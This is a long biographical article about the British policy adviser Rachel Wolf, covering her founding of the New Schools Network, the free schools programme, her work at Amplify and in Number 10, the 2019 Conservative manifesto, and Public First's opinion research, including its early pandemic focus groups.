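# Rachel Wolf: from education policy to Public First and its research on AI

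## Founding the New Schools Network, 2006 to 2013

Rachel Wolf is a British policy adviser who has worked on education, technology and public opinion, at first for Conservative politicians and since 2016 mainly through her own consultancy. She came to notice in 2009, when at 24 she founded the New Schools Network (NSN), a charity that helped parents, teachers and others to open state-funded schools outside council control. Her posts, in order:

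- 2006: researcher for Boris Johnson, then Conservative spokesman on higher education
- until 2009: adviser to Michael Gove, then Conservative spokesman on schools
- 2009 to 2013: founder and director of NSN
- from 2013: Amplify, a New York education technology company that belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation
- September 2015 to August 2016: adviser on technology, innovation and education in the Number 10 Policy Unit, the group that develops policy for the prime minister
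- 2016: co-founder, with her husband James Frayne, of the consultancy Public First and of the campaign group Parents and Teachers for Excellence
- 2019: co-author of the Conservative election manifesto

The Downing Street dates come from *Rachel Wolf*, an entry in Powerbase, a wiki critical of lobbying. Most of the other dates come from *Profile*, Dickens's 2019 interview for the trade paper Schools Week. In 2026, The Spectator's *Rachel Wolf* still described Wolf as a founding partner of Public First.

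### From Cambridge to Gove's team

Wolf read natural sciences at Cambridge but dropped the idea of postgraduate research because she did not get on with chemistry. In 2006, while backpacking in Mexico, she saw the job with Johnson advertised in an email alert. The application required two essays, one on universities. According to the newspaper profile *Time for change* (Wilce, 2009), she flew home overnight and had her interview two hours after landing. The job led to work on Johnson's campaign for mayor of London and a place in Gove's education team, alongside Dominic Cummings, later Johnson's chief adviser in Downing Street, and Nick Timothy, later Theresa May's joint chief of staff. Wolf's mother, Alison Wolf, is a professor who works on education and employment and wrote a review of vocational education for the government in 2011.

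Wolf helped to shape Gove's policy on who may run a state school. In England, local councils had run most of them. From 2002 the Labour government created academies, state schools that are funded directly by central government and independent of the council. There were 203 of them by the 2010 election, according to *‘Free Schools’* (2015), an Oxford thesis on the policy. A free school has the same legal status as an academy, but it is a new school proposed and founded by an outside group. It must take pupils of all abilities and may set its own curriculum, staff pay and school day, but its providers may not make a profit from it. Before the law changed, parents or teachers could rarely get permission to start a new school unless their area was short of places, as Wolf (2010) explained in *Why not start your own school?*, an article in The Spectator.

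Her models came from Sweden and the United States, where independent organisations run publicly funded charter schools that a public authority can close if they fail. Wolf went to New York to study charter schools in February 2009, according to Wilce, or in 2008, according to Powerbase. She was particularly struck by a building that housed two schools. She told Wilce that the children at the ordinary school on the first two floors had no aspirations. The third floor housed a school run by the Knowledge Is Power Program (KIPP), a charter network started by two teachers in their twenties, and every child there expected to go to college. Wolf also found a template for her own organisation in a centre that advised people who wanted to open charter schools. Its head, James Merriman, became an NSN adviser. Joel Klein, then in charge of the city's schools, turned down a seat on NSN's council, according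 to Powerbase's *New Schools Network*.

Sources disagree on when Wolf left Gove. Dickens says she left in 2010 to found the charity, but that date is a year late. The Charity Commission's register entry, *New Schools Network*, dates the company to 6 July 2009 and the charity to 14 October 2009. Wilce, writing on 12 November 2009, already called Wolf a former adviser. Dickens also reports that Wolf worked for Johnson for a year from 2006 and then for Gove for a year and a half, which would have ended before 2010.

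### What NSN did for a group

For its first months, NSN ran entirely on private donations and had no programme to serve, though there might be one if the Conservatives won. Wolf recalled in an article for the website ConservativeHome that she spent most of that time "identifying and cajoling" people who might found a school (Wolf, 2022). Many were nervous, and opponents put heavy pressure on the teachers among them. For political as much as educational reasons, she wanted enough groups ready on the day the law changed. If only a handful of schools opened, a later government could easily reverse the policy, and unions could aim a national campaign at each one.

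NSN then published a proposed application form before the election. The political journalist James Forsyth praised it as free of jargon in *How to set up a school*. Wolf's team wrote the questions and asked people who had run similar programmes abroad to check them. This gave a small charity unusual influence, since the questions on an application form largely determine what applicants have to prove.

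After Gove became education secretary in May 2010, a group proposing a school went through roughly these stages. It first contacted NSN. The department's website told all proposers that they must do so, according to *The charity that advises free school proposers is under fire* (2010), a Guardian article by Tom Clark reposted on the blog Have Good News. The group then assembled a team with the skills to run a school and spent months talking to local parents, whose signatures it needed on a petition. Wolf explained in *Free schools signal a real revolution*, in early 2012, that parents had to state that this particular school would be their first choice for their child. NSN ran training sessions and conferences several times a year, where founders also met one another. It coached the group on its application, and officials sent weak forms back to the charity for more work. The government decided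 whether to approve the application.

Wolf acknowledged that busy parents in poor areas were less likely to follow a new policy closely. NSN started a development programme that gave money and support to groups in these areas. The first to join included a secondary school for a former mining community in Durham, a school for autistic children, and one in Liverpool for pupils excluded from other schools.

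She criticised the department she worked with because its officials insisted on finding and buying every site themselves and forbade groups to look for premises before they applied. She compared this to driving with the handbrake on.

### The case for letting parents choose

Wolf argued that rich families could already choose their children's schools, and she wanted free schools to extend that choice to others. Good state schools push up house prices nearby, so families with money buy homes in the catchment area or pay private fees, and everyone else takes what is left. In *Time to let teachers run the show* (Tes, 2009), she wrote that a home in the right area could cost more than double. Some parents had resorted to fraud to get a place.

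She also argued that parents would use the choice well. "Parents know what is best for their children," she told Wilce, and if they dislike what is on offer they should be free to set up an alternative. Ten years later, she told Dickens that the same idea was the root of her politics, and that she had always trusted individuals and families more than the state to make decisions. She had voted Labour at university. She said officials in government focused on a "tiny percentage" of dysfunctional parents and designed policy around them.

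The scheme relies heavily on trust in parents. That trust explains both the petition and the penalty for failure, since a school that parents avoid loses its pupils and its money. Wolf also wanted the state to turn away groups that planned extremist teaching, inspect the schools it approved, and close bad schools or replace their leaders. But she wanted it to judge a school on how well children learn and leave the methods to the head. In *The schools we want*, Wolf (2009) also argued that competition from new schools pushes nearby ones to do better, so that even children who never attend a free school gain.

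She relied heavily on evidence from New York, where a study had found that charter schools cut the gap between pupils from the richest and poorest areas by 86 per cent in maths and by 66 to 70 per cent in English (she gave slightly different figures at different times). The writer Melissa Benn challenged this evidence in a 2011 debate with Wolf in Prospect magazine, *Education minister Michael Gove champions free schools*, shortly before the first free schools opened. Benn cited a larger study, by Stanford University in 2009, in which only 17 per cent of charter schools did better than ordinary state schools in maths, 46 per cent did about the same and 37 per cent did worse. Wolf answered that the Stanford results varied by state, and that the good states combined freedom for schools with strict approval and oversight. That is a fair reading, but it narrows her case to free schools under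 a demanding regulator, with New York as an example of what a good system can do rather than of how charter schools usually perform.

They also disagreed about what parents want. Wolf pointed to thousands of signatures in Hackney for a new free school. Benn replied that when the borough consulted parents, only a tiny minority picked the free school option. More seriously, Benn argued that schools with control over their own admissions tend to choose their pupils, and that this, more than house prices, keeps poorer children out of the best schools. If so, more choice could lead schools to compete for children who are easy to teach. Wolf denied that good schools succeed by exclusion, but in 2011 neither had English data on free schools to settle the point.

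### The grant, the donors and the information requests

In June 2010, weeks after Gove took office, his department gave NSN £500,000 to advise would-be founders. It did not advertise the work or invite other bids, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The Cummings and goings of Michael Gove’s special advisers* (2011). In an email leaked the following year, Cummings wrote that Gove was telling civil servants to "find a way to give NSN cash without delay", and warned that otherwise no new schools would start. Cummings had volunteered for NSN in June 2010 and then worked for it as a freelancer from July to December, according to Civil Society's *Leaked emails spark criticism of Gove’s fast-tracked charity grant*. HuffPost's *Whitehall Leaked Emails Show Michael Gove's Fast-Track Grant For Free Schools* quoted Andy Burnham, then Labour's education spokesman, as saying that there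 appeared to be a conflict of interest at the very least.

Two official inquiries found no breach. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities, looked into a complaint from the Labour MP Lisa Nandy and closed the case in November 2010, though it reminded the trustees to stay politically impartial. The cabinet secretary, Gus O'Donnell, concluded that the award had broken no codes, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Gove aide given parliamentary pass while at New Schools Network* (2011). Wolf told Dickens in Schools Week that many education organisations at the time received money without having to bid. This may well be true, but few of them had a director who had just left the minister's own team. The Department for Education held competitions for later grants, including the one it announced for 2014 to 2016.

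NSN did not name its donors. Wolf told Wilce in 2009 that they were "a relatively small number of individuals" with a long-standing interest in education projects, especially academies, and that she would never take money from a political party. Dickens raised the criticism again in 2019 but printed no reply from her on this point. Donations mattered most before the election. According to Charity Commission figures, government grants made up £2.24 million of NSN's £2.31 million income in the year to March 2020, so by then an undisclosed donor could have had little financial influence.

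The third complaint was about freedom of information, the law that lets anyone ask a public body for its records. A spokesman for NSN, reportedly Cummings, said it would "never" answer such a request. Wolf defended this to Dickens, arguing that NSN was not a government organisation and had no duty to answer, and that some requests were improper. She said one trade union had asked for the names of all teachers thinking of opening a free school, and that publishing them could have been "devastating personally to those teachers, not to say illegal".

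Her example is a good reason to refuse that request, but not the rest. NSN was doing a job for the Department for Education with the department's money, and founders had nowhere else to go, so a refusal by the charity hid part of a public programme. The department itself still had to answer such requests. In July 2010 it published *Free schools*, its response to a request about the 720 parties that had shown interest in free schools, either directly or through NSN.

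### How the schools turned out

The first 24 free schools opened in September 2011. Wolf later recalled that more than 80 had opened within 18 months of the 2010 election and almost 300 within the parliament. She must have dated the first figure too early, because she wrote in a 2012 article that 24 were open and over 70 were due to open that autumn. Even so, far more opened than the half a dozen per parliament that one former cabinet minister had predicted to her. By January 2025 there were 530 mainstream free schools with over 250,000 pupils, plus about 200 more for pupils with special needs, pupils outside mainstream education and 16- to 19-year-olds.

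It is hard to measure whether free schools teach better, because families who choose them may differ from those who do not. To account for this, Cook, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Do free schools increase opportunities and reduce disparities*, compared the results of pupils at secondary free schools with those of older siblings who had started secondary school before the free school opened. They used families in which no child attended a free school as a baseline. The free school pupils were 4.6 percentage points more likely to get five good GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, including English and maths. For an average pupil, that is a rise from 56.5 to 61.1 per cent. In the most deprived areas, the gain was 3.6 points. Free school pupils also missed less school, and more of them went on to A-levels.

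Parents may have chosen the free school because an older child had a bad time elsewhere, in which case the younger one might have done better anyway. The researchers tested for this weakness in their method. Their study is still the best evidence available, and for secondary schools it favours Wolf. For primary schools, two earlier studies that Cook and colleagues review found that free schools did worse than similar schools. It is also unclear whether innovation explains the secondary results, since less than a third of secondary free schools had a genuinely new approach to their curriculum or ethos.

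Her claim about competition has found less support. The Nuffield Foundation's *Competitive effects of free schools on student outcomes in neighbouring schools* summarises a project in which Rob Higham and colleagues at University College London compared free schools that opened between 2011 and 2020 with their nine nearest neighbours. Neighbouring primaries did not improve on average. Neighbouring secondaries improved modestly, but the gains went to schools whose intake had become better off, while those that took on more disadvantaged pupils did not improve. Heads who felt the competition mostly spent money on their school's appeal and rarely on teaching. Segregation, particularly by ethnicity, rose around new primary free schools. These findings are close to what Benn had feared, although they do not cover the results of free school pupils themselves.

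Wolf handed over the directorship in 2013 to Natalie Evans, NSN's chief operating officer, but stayed on the board. The charity kept its government funding for 12 years. In March 2022 it lost the contract to a firm whose director, Charlotte Pearce Cornish, had been one of Wolf's first hires, as Staufenberg reported in Schools Week. The trustees announced that NSN would close, and Wolf wrote its obituary, in which she said that a small body of people who wanted the policy to happen had accomplished their mission. NSN stayed open, however, and gave out grants for a time. In January 2025 the trustees revived it as a lobbying organisation under Meg Powell-Chandler, a former Conservative adviser, to fight Labour's plans to restrict academies. Asked about its donors, the charity again did not commit to naming them, according to Whittaker in *New Schools Network revived to fight academies reform*.

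The programme has shrunk. In October 2024 the Labour government paused approved mainstream free schools that had not yet opened, partly because pupil numbers are falling. It also put forward a bill to end the rule that any new school must be a free school. New Schools Network's *Pupils have higher attendance, higher attainment* (2025) counted 44 projects under review that July. Ministers cancelled some of them in December 2025 and shelved 20 planned schools for vulnerable pupils soon after, according to New Schools Network's *News & Updates*, though most councils with special-needs or similar projects chose in early 2026 to go ahead. Andy Burnham, who had attacked the original grant, was the new prime minister by August 2026, and Powell-Chandler was arguing with him over whether his plans for devolution would add a layer of bureaucracy above schools.

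## Advising Downing Street and writing the 2019 manifesto

### Selling a curriculum to American schools

Wolf's first job in the technology industry was as a senior vice president at Amplify. Joel Klein, who had turned down a seat on NSN's council, ran the company. Rupert Murdoch had hired Klein in 2010 to build an education business for News Corporation, which bought Wireless Generation, an established testing firm, for $360 million as the base for the business.

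Amplify had three product lines, as Herold explained in *Big Hype, Hard Fall for News Corp.'s $1 Billion Ed-Tech Venture* (2015). Amplify Insight, the old Wireless Generation business, sold tests and data analysis to states and school districts. Amplify Access sold a tablet designed for classrooms. Amplify Learning was developing a digital curriculum to replace the big publishers' textbooks. The curriculum was at first meant to cover maths, science and English for every school year.

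Wolf's official biography says that she ran one of Amplify's "main product divisions" but doesn't name it. *Number 10 scraps education adviser role*, Vaughan's 2016 article for Tes, says that she led curriculum development, so the division was presumably Amplify Learning, the company's biggest bet. Its first major product, an English course for the middle grades with animations, games and readings by famous actors, came out in March 2014. By then districts were well into choosing their materials for the year, and few bought it. Sales disappointed again in 2015, and Amplify fell far short of its goal of 30,000 pupils.

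The tablets did no better. Most of the roughly 30,000 that Amplify sold went to one North Carolina district, which temporarily stopped using them in 2013 because so many broke. Consultants told Herold that News Corporation should never have competed with consumer devices such as the iPad, and that it had expected schools to drop familiar publishers far too quickly. They criticised the business plan rather than the lessons, so the failure is weak evidence about the quality of Wolf's own work.

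News Corporation had invested about $1 billion in Amplify by the time it put the company up for sale in August 2015. On 30 September, News Corp (2015) announced that it had sold the Insight and Learning businesses to a management team backed by private investors. Klein was among the buyers, according to Education Week's *News Corp. Sells Amplify to Joel Klein* (2015). The curriculum continued after Murdoch's ownership ended, but Wolf had already returned to London.

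### A year in the Policy Unit

Camilla Cavendish, a former newspaper columnist working in Number 10, hired Wolf to cover technology, innovation and education. In *Rachel Wolf to Number 10*, Forsyth took the appointment as a sign that Cavendish wanted practical ideas from the Policy Unit as well as "blue sky thinking".

Advisers in the unit work mostly out of public view, and outsiders linked Wolf by name to only one project, a strategy for technology in schools. Jim Knight, a former Labour schools minister who had moved into the education technology business, said she told a meeting in January 2016 that the government would have such a strategy within a year. Powerbase quotes him and also states that Wolf was writing it. She left seven months after the meeting. The Department for Education did not publish its *Education Technology Strategy* until April 2019, a date that a ministerial speech,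 *Science Minister outlines the UK's world-leading role in EdTech*, helps to confirm. It is unknown whether any of Wolf's work survived in it.

When Theresa May replaced David Cameron in July 2016, Wolf was one of only two members of his team to stay on, according to Vaughan. She resigned within weeks. May did not plan to replace her directly, because she wanted advisers with wider briefs, such as "economics and industrial policy". Vaughan expected Nick Timothy, May's joint chief of staff and a former director of NSN, to become more involved in education. In January 2017, however, Number 10 appointed Mike Crowhurst, another NSN director, as its head of education (Tes, *Number 10 appoints former teacher as head of education*, 2017).

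Wolf told Dickens in 2019 that she had left because it was "remarkably difficult to get things done". She had voted to leave the European Union but blamed the "distraction" of Brexit for part of the loss of energy in school reform. She also considered Gove's reforms unfinished. Asked about the contest to succeed May, she said she would pick Johnson to get the party through the next election, but that he had not yet proven, as Gove had, that he could transform the country. A few months later she helped write Johnson's manifesto.

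### Who wrote the manifesto

Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 and held a general election that December. Before the campaign, Forsyth reported in The Spectator that two people would "hold the pen" on the manifesto: Munira Mirza, the head of the Policy Unit, and Wolf, by then a partner at Public First. A panel of cabinet ministers, including Gove, oversaw them, and a deputy chairman of the party collected suggestions from MPs. After the Conservatives won, ConservativeHome (2019) wrote that Wolf had "co-masterminded" the document with Mirza, but Wolf called it "a major team effort" in *I co-wrote this Conservative manifesto* (2019), published four days after the vote.

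Wolf's later recollections also limit how much credit she can take for the manifesto. She told Jeraj, for the New Statesman article *The secret life of an election pledge*, that the party had settled its basic approach months before polling day. The main pledges, including "Get Brexit Done", were in place by its October conference. She remembered the drafting as "relatively open and collaborative". In 2017, by contrast, May's team had guarded its text closely, and critics heavily criticised several of the promises once they saw them. Danny Kruger, who also worked on the 2019 document, recalled 20 or 25 people from conservative think tanks pitching ideas around the cabinet table.

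The Conservative Policy Forum's *The Conservative Party Manifesto* (2019) also traced 57 per cent of the commitments to ideas from its local groups of party members. The forum was measuring its own influence, so it probably counted generously, and several people can propose the same popular idea. Still, the manifesto had so many contributors that writing the text is poor evidence of having thought of the policies.

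Wolf's role was to draft the manifesto and, with Mirza, to shape it. None of these accounts credits her with a particular pledge, and at least one pledge fits poorly with her own views. The party promised to "cement" Opportunity Areas, a scheme to raise school standards in places with poor results. Earlier in 2019, Wolf had expressed doubts about the scheme to Dickens. She thought the government should have tied school improvement more closely to its industrial strategy.

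### A short list of promises

The Conservative Party's *Get Brexit Done Unleash Britain's Potential* (2019) opens with a list headed "My Guarantee", in Johnson's name. It starts with a promise to leave the European Union in January. Six more follow:

- extra money for the NHS, with 50,000 more nurses and 50 million more GP appointments a year
- "20,000 more police and tougher sentencing for criminals"
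- a points-based immigration system
- millions more each week for science, schools, apprenticeships and infrastructure
- net zero carbon emissions by 2050
- no rise in the rates of income tax, VAT or National Insurance

Science was among the manifesto's headline promises. The party promised "the fastest ever increase in domestic public R&D spending" and set a target of 2.4 per cent of GDP for public and private research and development combined. Some of the money would go to a new agency, run at arm's length from ministers, to fund "high-risk, high-payoff research". The manifesto listed artificial intelligence among the industries where Britain could take a lead, alongside life sciences, clean energy, space, design, computing and robotics. The party would also increase the tax credit for companies' research and review the rules so that spending on cloud computing and data might count.

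These pledges were less firm than they sounded. The innovation foundation Nesta pointed out that the 2.4 per cent target no longer had the 2027 deadline the government had set two years earlier. Johnson had also recently promised to double public research spending to £18 billion a year. The manifesto left that figure out, and its costings instead included an extra £7.3 billion over four years.

Wolf wrote that the party chose its priorities to suit the voters it wanted. In her experience, Conservatives too often divided the country into the wealthy and the poor, and thought that compassion meant helping people with "chaotic and desperate lives". Most people, she argued, were neither wealthy nor poor. They worked, brought up their children well and coped most of the time, but depended entirely on the state for everyday services. She called them "Just About Managing", a phrase she attributed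 to her husband, James Frayne. She was applying her old complaint about officials and dysfunctional parents to her own party.

She named three concerns that the writers had addressed throughout the text: fairness, public services and place. Fairness meant that the system should reward effort, help people in real need and punish those who break the rules. Migrants, for example, would have to contribute for several years before they could claim benefits. The concern with place explains the attention to towns, buses and the railway lines that closed in the 1960s. She also put research under place, since the larger science budget was meant for regional growth as well as for risky new ideas.

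Several economists and commentators thought the manifesto contained too little. The Resolution Foundation's *Oven-ready, safety-first* (2019) called it "very modest". By the think tank's count, the Conservatives proposed £3 billion of additional day-to-day spending, against Labour's £83 billion. They had no plan for social care, although Johnson had promised one on the steps of Downing Street. The Resolution Foundation and Hardman (2019), in The Spectator, both attributed this caution to the 2017 election, when May's proposals on paying for care, which opponents named the "dementia tax", badly damaged her campaign. In *Don’t expect those carefully costed manifesto promises to become reality* (2019), the Institute for Fiscal Studies found it "utterly inconceivable" that so thin a text was a real plan for five years.

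A writer in the New Statesman disagreed, arguing that the programme was as transformative as Labour's but that the Conservatives preferred to change things "by stealth". That argument fits Brexit better than the rest of the programme, since leaving the single market and the customs union was a very large change. Maddox (2019), in *General Election 2019*, was about right to call the manifesto "strikingly cautious" on everything except Brexit.

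The caution worked as a way to win the election, and ConservativeHome ranked the manifesto with the party's short one of 1979 as a model of its kind. But ministers and officials also use a manifesto to guide their work in government, and the critics had the better case on that point. Wolf partly conceded this, writing that the pledges "sounded deliberately simple" but that fulfilling them would take five years and a different kind of civil service.

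### Reforming the civil service

She set out what that might mean in The Daily Telegraph on 2 January 2020. By then Dominic Cummings was Johnson's chief adviser, and Wolf wrote as an outsider who knew his thinking well. Newspapers had widely reported plans to merge or abolish departments. Wolf wrote that these were a "tiny fraction" of what was coming and that officials were "woefully unprepared" for the rest. PoliticsHome's *Civil service 'woefully underprepared' for reform battle with Dominic Cummings* quotes the article at length.

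Her main criticism was that officials change jobs too quickly. She argued that anyone who spent more than 18 months in a post seemed to have stalled, because the civil service valued "transferable" skills over knowledge of a subject. Officials moved on before anyone could hold them to account for results, and departments lost the knowledge they had built up. She also thought that too many officials had humanities degrees and that too many treated special interests, rather than the public, as their customers. She expected the government to keep people on projects they understood, rethink officials' pay and numbers, and train them in data science, systems thinking and "super-forecasting", the practice of making careful predictions and checking them against events. She said she would not be surprised if officials and political advisers had to sit exams. The manifesto had touched on these ideas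 only briefly, in a line about improving "the use of data, data science and evidence" in government.

Dave Penman, general secretary of the FDA, the union for senior civil servants, called her language "insulting". In The Independent's *Boris Johnson’s plans to shake up civil service condemned as ‘insulting’*, he said that every senior post was open to outside candidates, so nobody was promoted simply for waiting. He said officials changed jobs often because pay had stagnated for a decade and moving was the only way to get a pay rise. He also thought the proposals were more modest than the changes of 2010 to 2015, when the service cut its resources by a fifth.

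Penman and Wolf were closer than this exchange suggests, since both accepted that turnover was high and Wolf had herself called for a rethink of pay. But if Penman was right about the cause, exams and training would do little to keep people in post, and the government would have to spend money. The Guardian (2020) took roughly this view in an editorial. It accepted that the state too often delivered projects late and over budget, and that ministers were entitled to act, but doubted that such a stretched service could improve much without investment.

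In *Reforming the civil service needs more than a smart Dominic Cummings blogpost*, Haddon raised a more practical objection for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. She agreed with much of Cummings's critique but argued that a hostile tone makes reform harder, because civil servants have to carry it out. A committee had proposed similar reforms in 1968 with the prime minister's support, but its description of officials as "amateurs" had made the changes harder to get accepted. She also warned that a crisis could easily distract the prime minister, and within three months the country was in lockdown.

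### The voters of 2019 and what they got

When asked in 2021 which policies had won the election, Wolf played down her own manifesto. "Most people don't read manifestos," she told The London Economic, adding that most people in politics don't either. She thought voters had instead noticed that the party cared about towns and small cities, many of them former industrial places where high streets had emptied and people no longer felt safe. She disliked the government's own slogans, saying that people in these towns felt ignored rather than "left behind" or in need of "levelling up".

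Polling supports the first part of her account better than the second. *Taking stock of the Conservative manifesto* (Nickson, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) cites a YouGov poll that asked people after the election which Conservative commitments they could recall. In that poll, 43 per cent remembered something on Brexit and 22 per cent something on the NHS, and no other subject reached more than 10 per cent. Voters may have noticed a general concern for towns without remembering a pledge. But on these figures they remembered Brexit most, and Wolf says surprisingly little about it in her explanation.

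Nickson and colleagues, also at the Institute for Government, went through the manifesto and rated each of the 287 commitments they could measure. By May 2021, well into the pandemic, they found the following:

| Progress | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Completed or on track | 137 |
| Underway | 75 |
| Yet to start | 55 |
| At risk or delayed | 16 |
| Abandoned | 4 |

This was a respectable record for 17 months dominated by Covid, but the government completed the easy promises first. Many of them involved spending money, holding a review or leaving something alone. Wolf had written in 2019 that within five years people must find it easier to see a GP and must think social care had improved. The government needed about 1,200 more GPs in the year to December 2020 to stay on course but gained 438, and it had made almost no progress on social care. By the end of 2021 it had completed or was on track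 with more than half of the pledges, but 41 were at risk or late, according to the Institute for Government's *IfG in the news*. Johnson also raised National Insurance, which broke one of the six guarantees outright.

Wolf had always said the work would take time, and in 2021 she doubted that voters would see the results of serious economic change within one parliament. The party replaced Johnson in 2022, before the parliament ended. During the leadership contest, she observed that the candidates barely mentioned the pledges on the NHS and skills. The Institute for Government cited her remark as a sign that the next prime minister might quietly drop the pledges.

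Her verdict has since become harsher. "This has been an abysmal decade for Britain," Wolf wrote in *How do we stop Britain's decline?* (2026), published ten years to the day after the Brexit referendum. She blamed distraction from policy, constant changes of leader and a collapse of trust in politics. The Conservatives governed for eight of those ten years, including four and a half after winning the 2019 election on the manifesto she helped to write.

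In 2019 she had warned that the party had "no deep bond" with its new supporters and would have to build one, which it failed to do. After the 2025 local elections she argued on a Spectator podcast that the rise of Nigel Farage's Reform UK should have surprised nobody, because it drew on the same anti-political majority that had decided the referendum and the 2019 election. A year later, when voters in Makerfield, Greater Manchester, elected Andy Burnham, she reported that people in her focus groups saw hope in him, though more for "a return to a nicer past" than for a different future.

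## Building Public First and the dispute over its government contract

### A campaigner and a policy adviser

Wolf founded Public First with her husband, James Frayne, who had spent his career running campaigns and studying public opinion. He began at Business for Sterling, which opposed Britain joining the euro. In 2004 he managed the campaign against an elected assembly for north-east England and won by a landslide, although the government supported the assembly. Powerbase's *James Frayne* also lists jobs at the TaxPayers' Alliance, a group that wants lower taxes, and at the lobbying agency Portland. Gove hired him from Portland in early 2011 as director of communications at the Department for Education, where he stayed until 2012. He worked for a communications agency in New York while Wolf was at Amplify, and by November 2014 he was director of policy and strategy at the think tank Policy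 Exchange.

In *Meet the People*, a 2013 book for companies, Frayne argued that they should rely less on lobbyists who work behind closed doors and more on campaigners who argue their case in public, as political parties do. Public First turned this advice into a business, promising on its website in 2016 to help clients to "move public opinion and to mobilise it on their behalf", according to Powerbase. Its methods included online advertising aimed at small groups of people, direct mail and, where needed, grassroots campaigning. The firm has never hidden this work, and a later page, Public First's *Opinion Research*, still offers to help organisations "understand and influence public opinion". Because the firm does more than measure opinion, readers of its research need to know whether the client paid it to measure opinion or to influence it.

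Some accounts say Wolf joined in April 2016 and others say September, but Companies House's *PUBLIC FIRST LIMITED* lists her as a director from 2 November 2016. It lists Frayne from 27 April 2016, the day the company was incorporated. Wolf had left Downing Street that August, so her directorship did not overlap with her government post.

The couple divided the work based on their earlier careers. Frayne, as chairman, led the campaigns and focus groups, and Wolf, as chief executive, led the policy work, according to Public First's *Team* page from before the firm's sale in 2025. Wolf later said they had wanted to help clients make better arguments, because she and many of her colleagues had worked in government and often "didn't get what we needed from the outside world".

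### Parents and Teachers for Excellence

In September 2016 the couple launched their first public campaign together, Parents and Teachers for Excellence (PTE), a group that wanted to shift the argument about schools from how they are governed to what happens in the classroom. Its launch statement, quoted by Tes, listed four aims: a curriculum built on subject knowledge, regular and rigorous assessment, a longer school day with more activities, and effective policies on behaviour. Wolf told Schools Week that the activities might include trips to museums or the theatre.

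PTE's public face was Rachel de Souza, head of the Inspiration Trust, a chain of academies. She said the group would take the debate away from "elites in Westminster and Whitehall" and recruit parents and teachers across the country. The day after the launch, Dickens revealed in *Vote Leave campaigner and Tory donor behind Parents and Teachers for Excellence* that the only other director was Jon Moynihan, a venture capitalist. Moynihan had given more than £70,000 to the Conservative Party and had chaired the finance committee of Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union. PTE described itself as "strictly non-partisan". It said a small group of philanthropists funded it but, like NSN, it refused to name its donors. Unlike NSN, it was a company and not a charity, so it was free to campaign politically.

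Critics accused the group of astroturfing, or presenting a campaign by a few sponsors as a movement of ordinary people. They had some grounds for suspicion. Frayne had earlier set up Doctors for Reform, which claimed to speak for 1,000 medical practitioners and also kept its funding private. PTE had six parent activists on its advisory council, but Powerbase found that its first list of supporters was full of policymakers, lobbyists and heads of academy chains. De Souza was also an unlikely advocate for parents, because her trust had taken over a school in Norwich after most respondents to an independent consultation opposed the move. The trust said that few parents had taken part.

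Wolf rejected the charge in her 2019 interview with Dickens. "I don't think PTE was pretending to be anything," she said, adding that it had been explicit about its purpose and was looking for people who agreed with it. Her answer is good on the group's aims, which PTE published along with the names of its council, but it does not cover the funding. The group's name suggested that it belonged to parents, who could not judge whose campaign they were joining without knowing who paid for it.

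In the same interview, Wolf was more open to parents who disagreed with her than PTE's programme might suggest. Some parents felt that schools had become exam hothouses, and she said that even if national tests were a good idea, a bad experience of them was "a policy failure". By 2017 PTE had its own director, the former headteacher Mark Lehain, and the couple's main business was Public First.

### From a focus group to a campaign

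Public First sells opinion research, economic analysis, and advice on policy and strategy. A client can buy one of these services or have the firm take an idea through all three.

Such a project often starts with focus groups. A recruiter finds a few people who share something relevant, such as age, region or stage of life, and a moderator leads them through a prepared list of topics. The client learns how these people reason, which words they use and which arguments they find unconvincing. The group is too small to show how many people in the country agree, so the firm also runs polls, usually of a few thousand. Its economists can then estimate what a problem costs or what a proposal would be worth. The policy staff write the proposal, and campaigners try to win support for it.

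The Wellcome Trust, a foundation that funds medical research, hired Public First to find out what the public and policymakers thought about research spending and how to secure more of it. In a separate study in February 2021, the firm polled 4,000 people, held 12 focus groups and reported that 40 per cent of Britons felt the past year had harmed their mental health. Its staff have also written a report on prisons for the trade union Community, studied how childcare costs affect women's careers, and run campaigns on carbon capture and home insulation.

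In 2024 Frayne gave a House of Lords committee an example of how polling and focus groups fit together. *James Frayne, founding partner, Public First—written evidence (FON0060)* reported a poll of 2,010 adults about trust in the news. It showed that working-class Leave voters outside the big cities were turning away from the BBC and other public broadcasters. Asked why they watched less, 44 per cent of this group said they could no longer trust the broadcasters as much. The reasons for this distrust came from focus groups, of which the firm was running several a week. Some of these voters thought the BBC wanted Brexit to fail, and some believed the media had driven Boris Johnson out of office because he had led the campaign for it.

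Frayne warned the committee that people remember poorly what they have watched, and that some subgroups in the poll were too small to rely on. He was less cautious when he estimated that the disgruntled Leave voters made up 15 to 20 per cent of the population. He gave this as his own view, and it rests partly on focus groups, which are a poor basis for a percentage. He also told the peers that the firm had worked for numerous technology companies, though his evidence was about attitudes to news.

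### Focus groups for the pandemic

The contract that made Public First widely known began as a small job. In early February 2020 the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, hired the firm to test ideas for a speech that Johnson planned to give before the budget. Neither Cummings, by then Johnson's chief adviser, nor Gove, the minister for the Cabinet Office, had any part in this appointment. The High Court judge O'Farrell (2021) sets out what happened next in *Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, using officials' emails and witness statements.

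By late February Cummings was worried that the government's publicity about Covid-19 was confusing people. On 27 February Alex Aiken, the head of government communications, asked his staff for research that he could show Number 10 the next day. One of them, Helen Stratton, knew that Public First was holding focus groups in Crawley that evening for the speech. She phoned the firm, passed on a discussion guide that another agency, Britain Thinks, had used the week before, and had the groups discuss the virus instead.

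Public First presented its results at a meeting in Number 10 on 28 February. Cummings strongly recommended that the firm continue alongside Britain Thinks, so the government could check one set of findings against the other, and Aiken agreed. Stratton wrote to a colleague that she "did question the value". The new work started on 3 March without a contract. Two weeks later Cummings had Gabriel Milland, a partner in the firm and a former civil servant, seconded to the government's communications team.

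The groups influenced some of the best-known messages of the pandemic. On 22 March, the day before the first lockdown, Frayne reported on a new slogan, "Stay at home, protect our NHS, save lives". He said it had done better than anything else the firm had tested, because people wanted the government to be blunt. The firm also tested ways to explain symptoms and studied how lockdown affected single parents and people with long-term illnesses.

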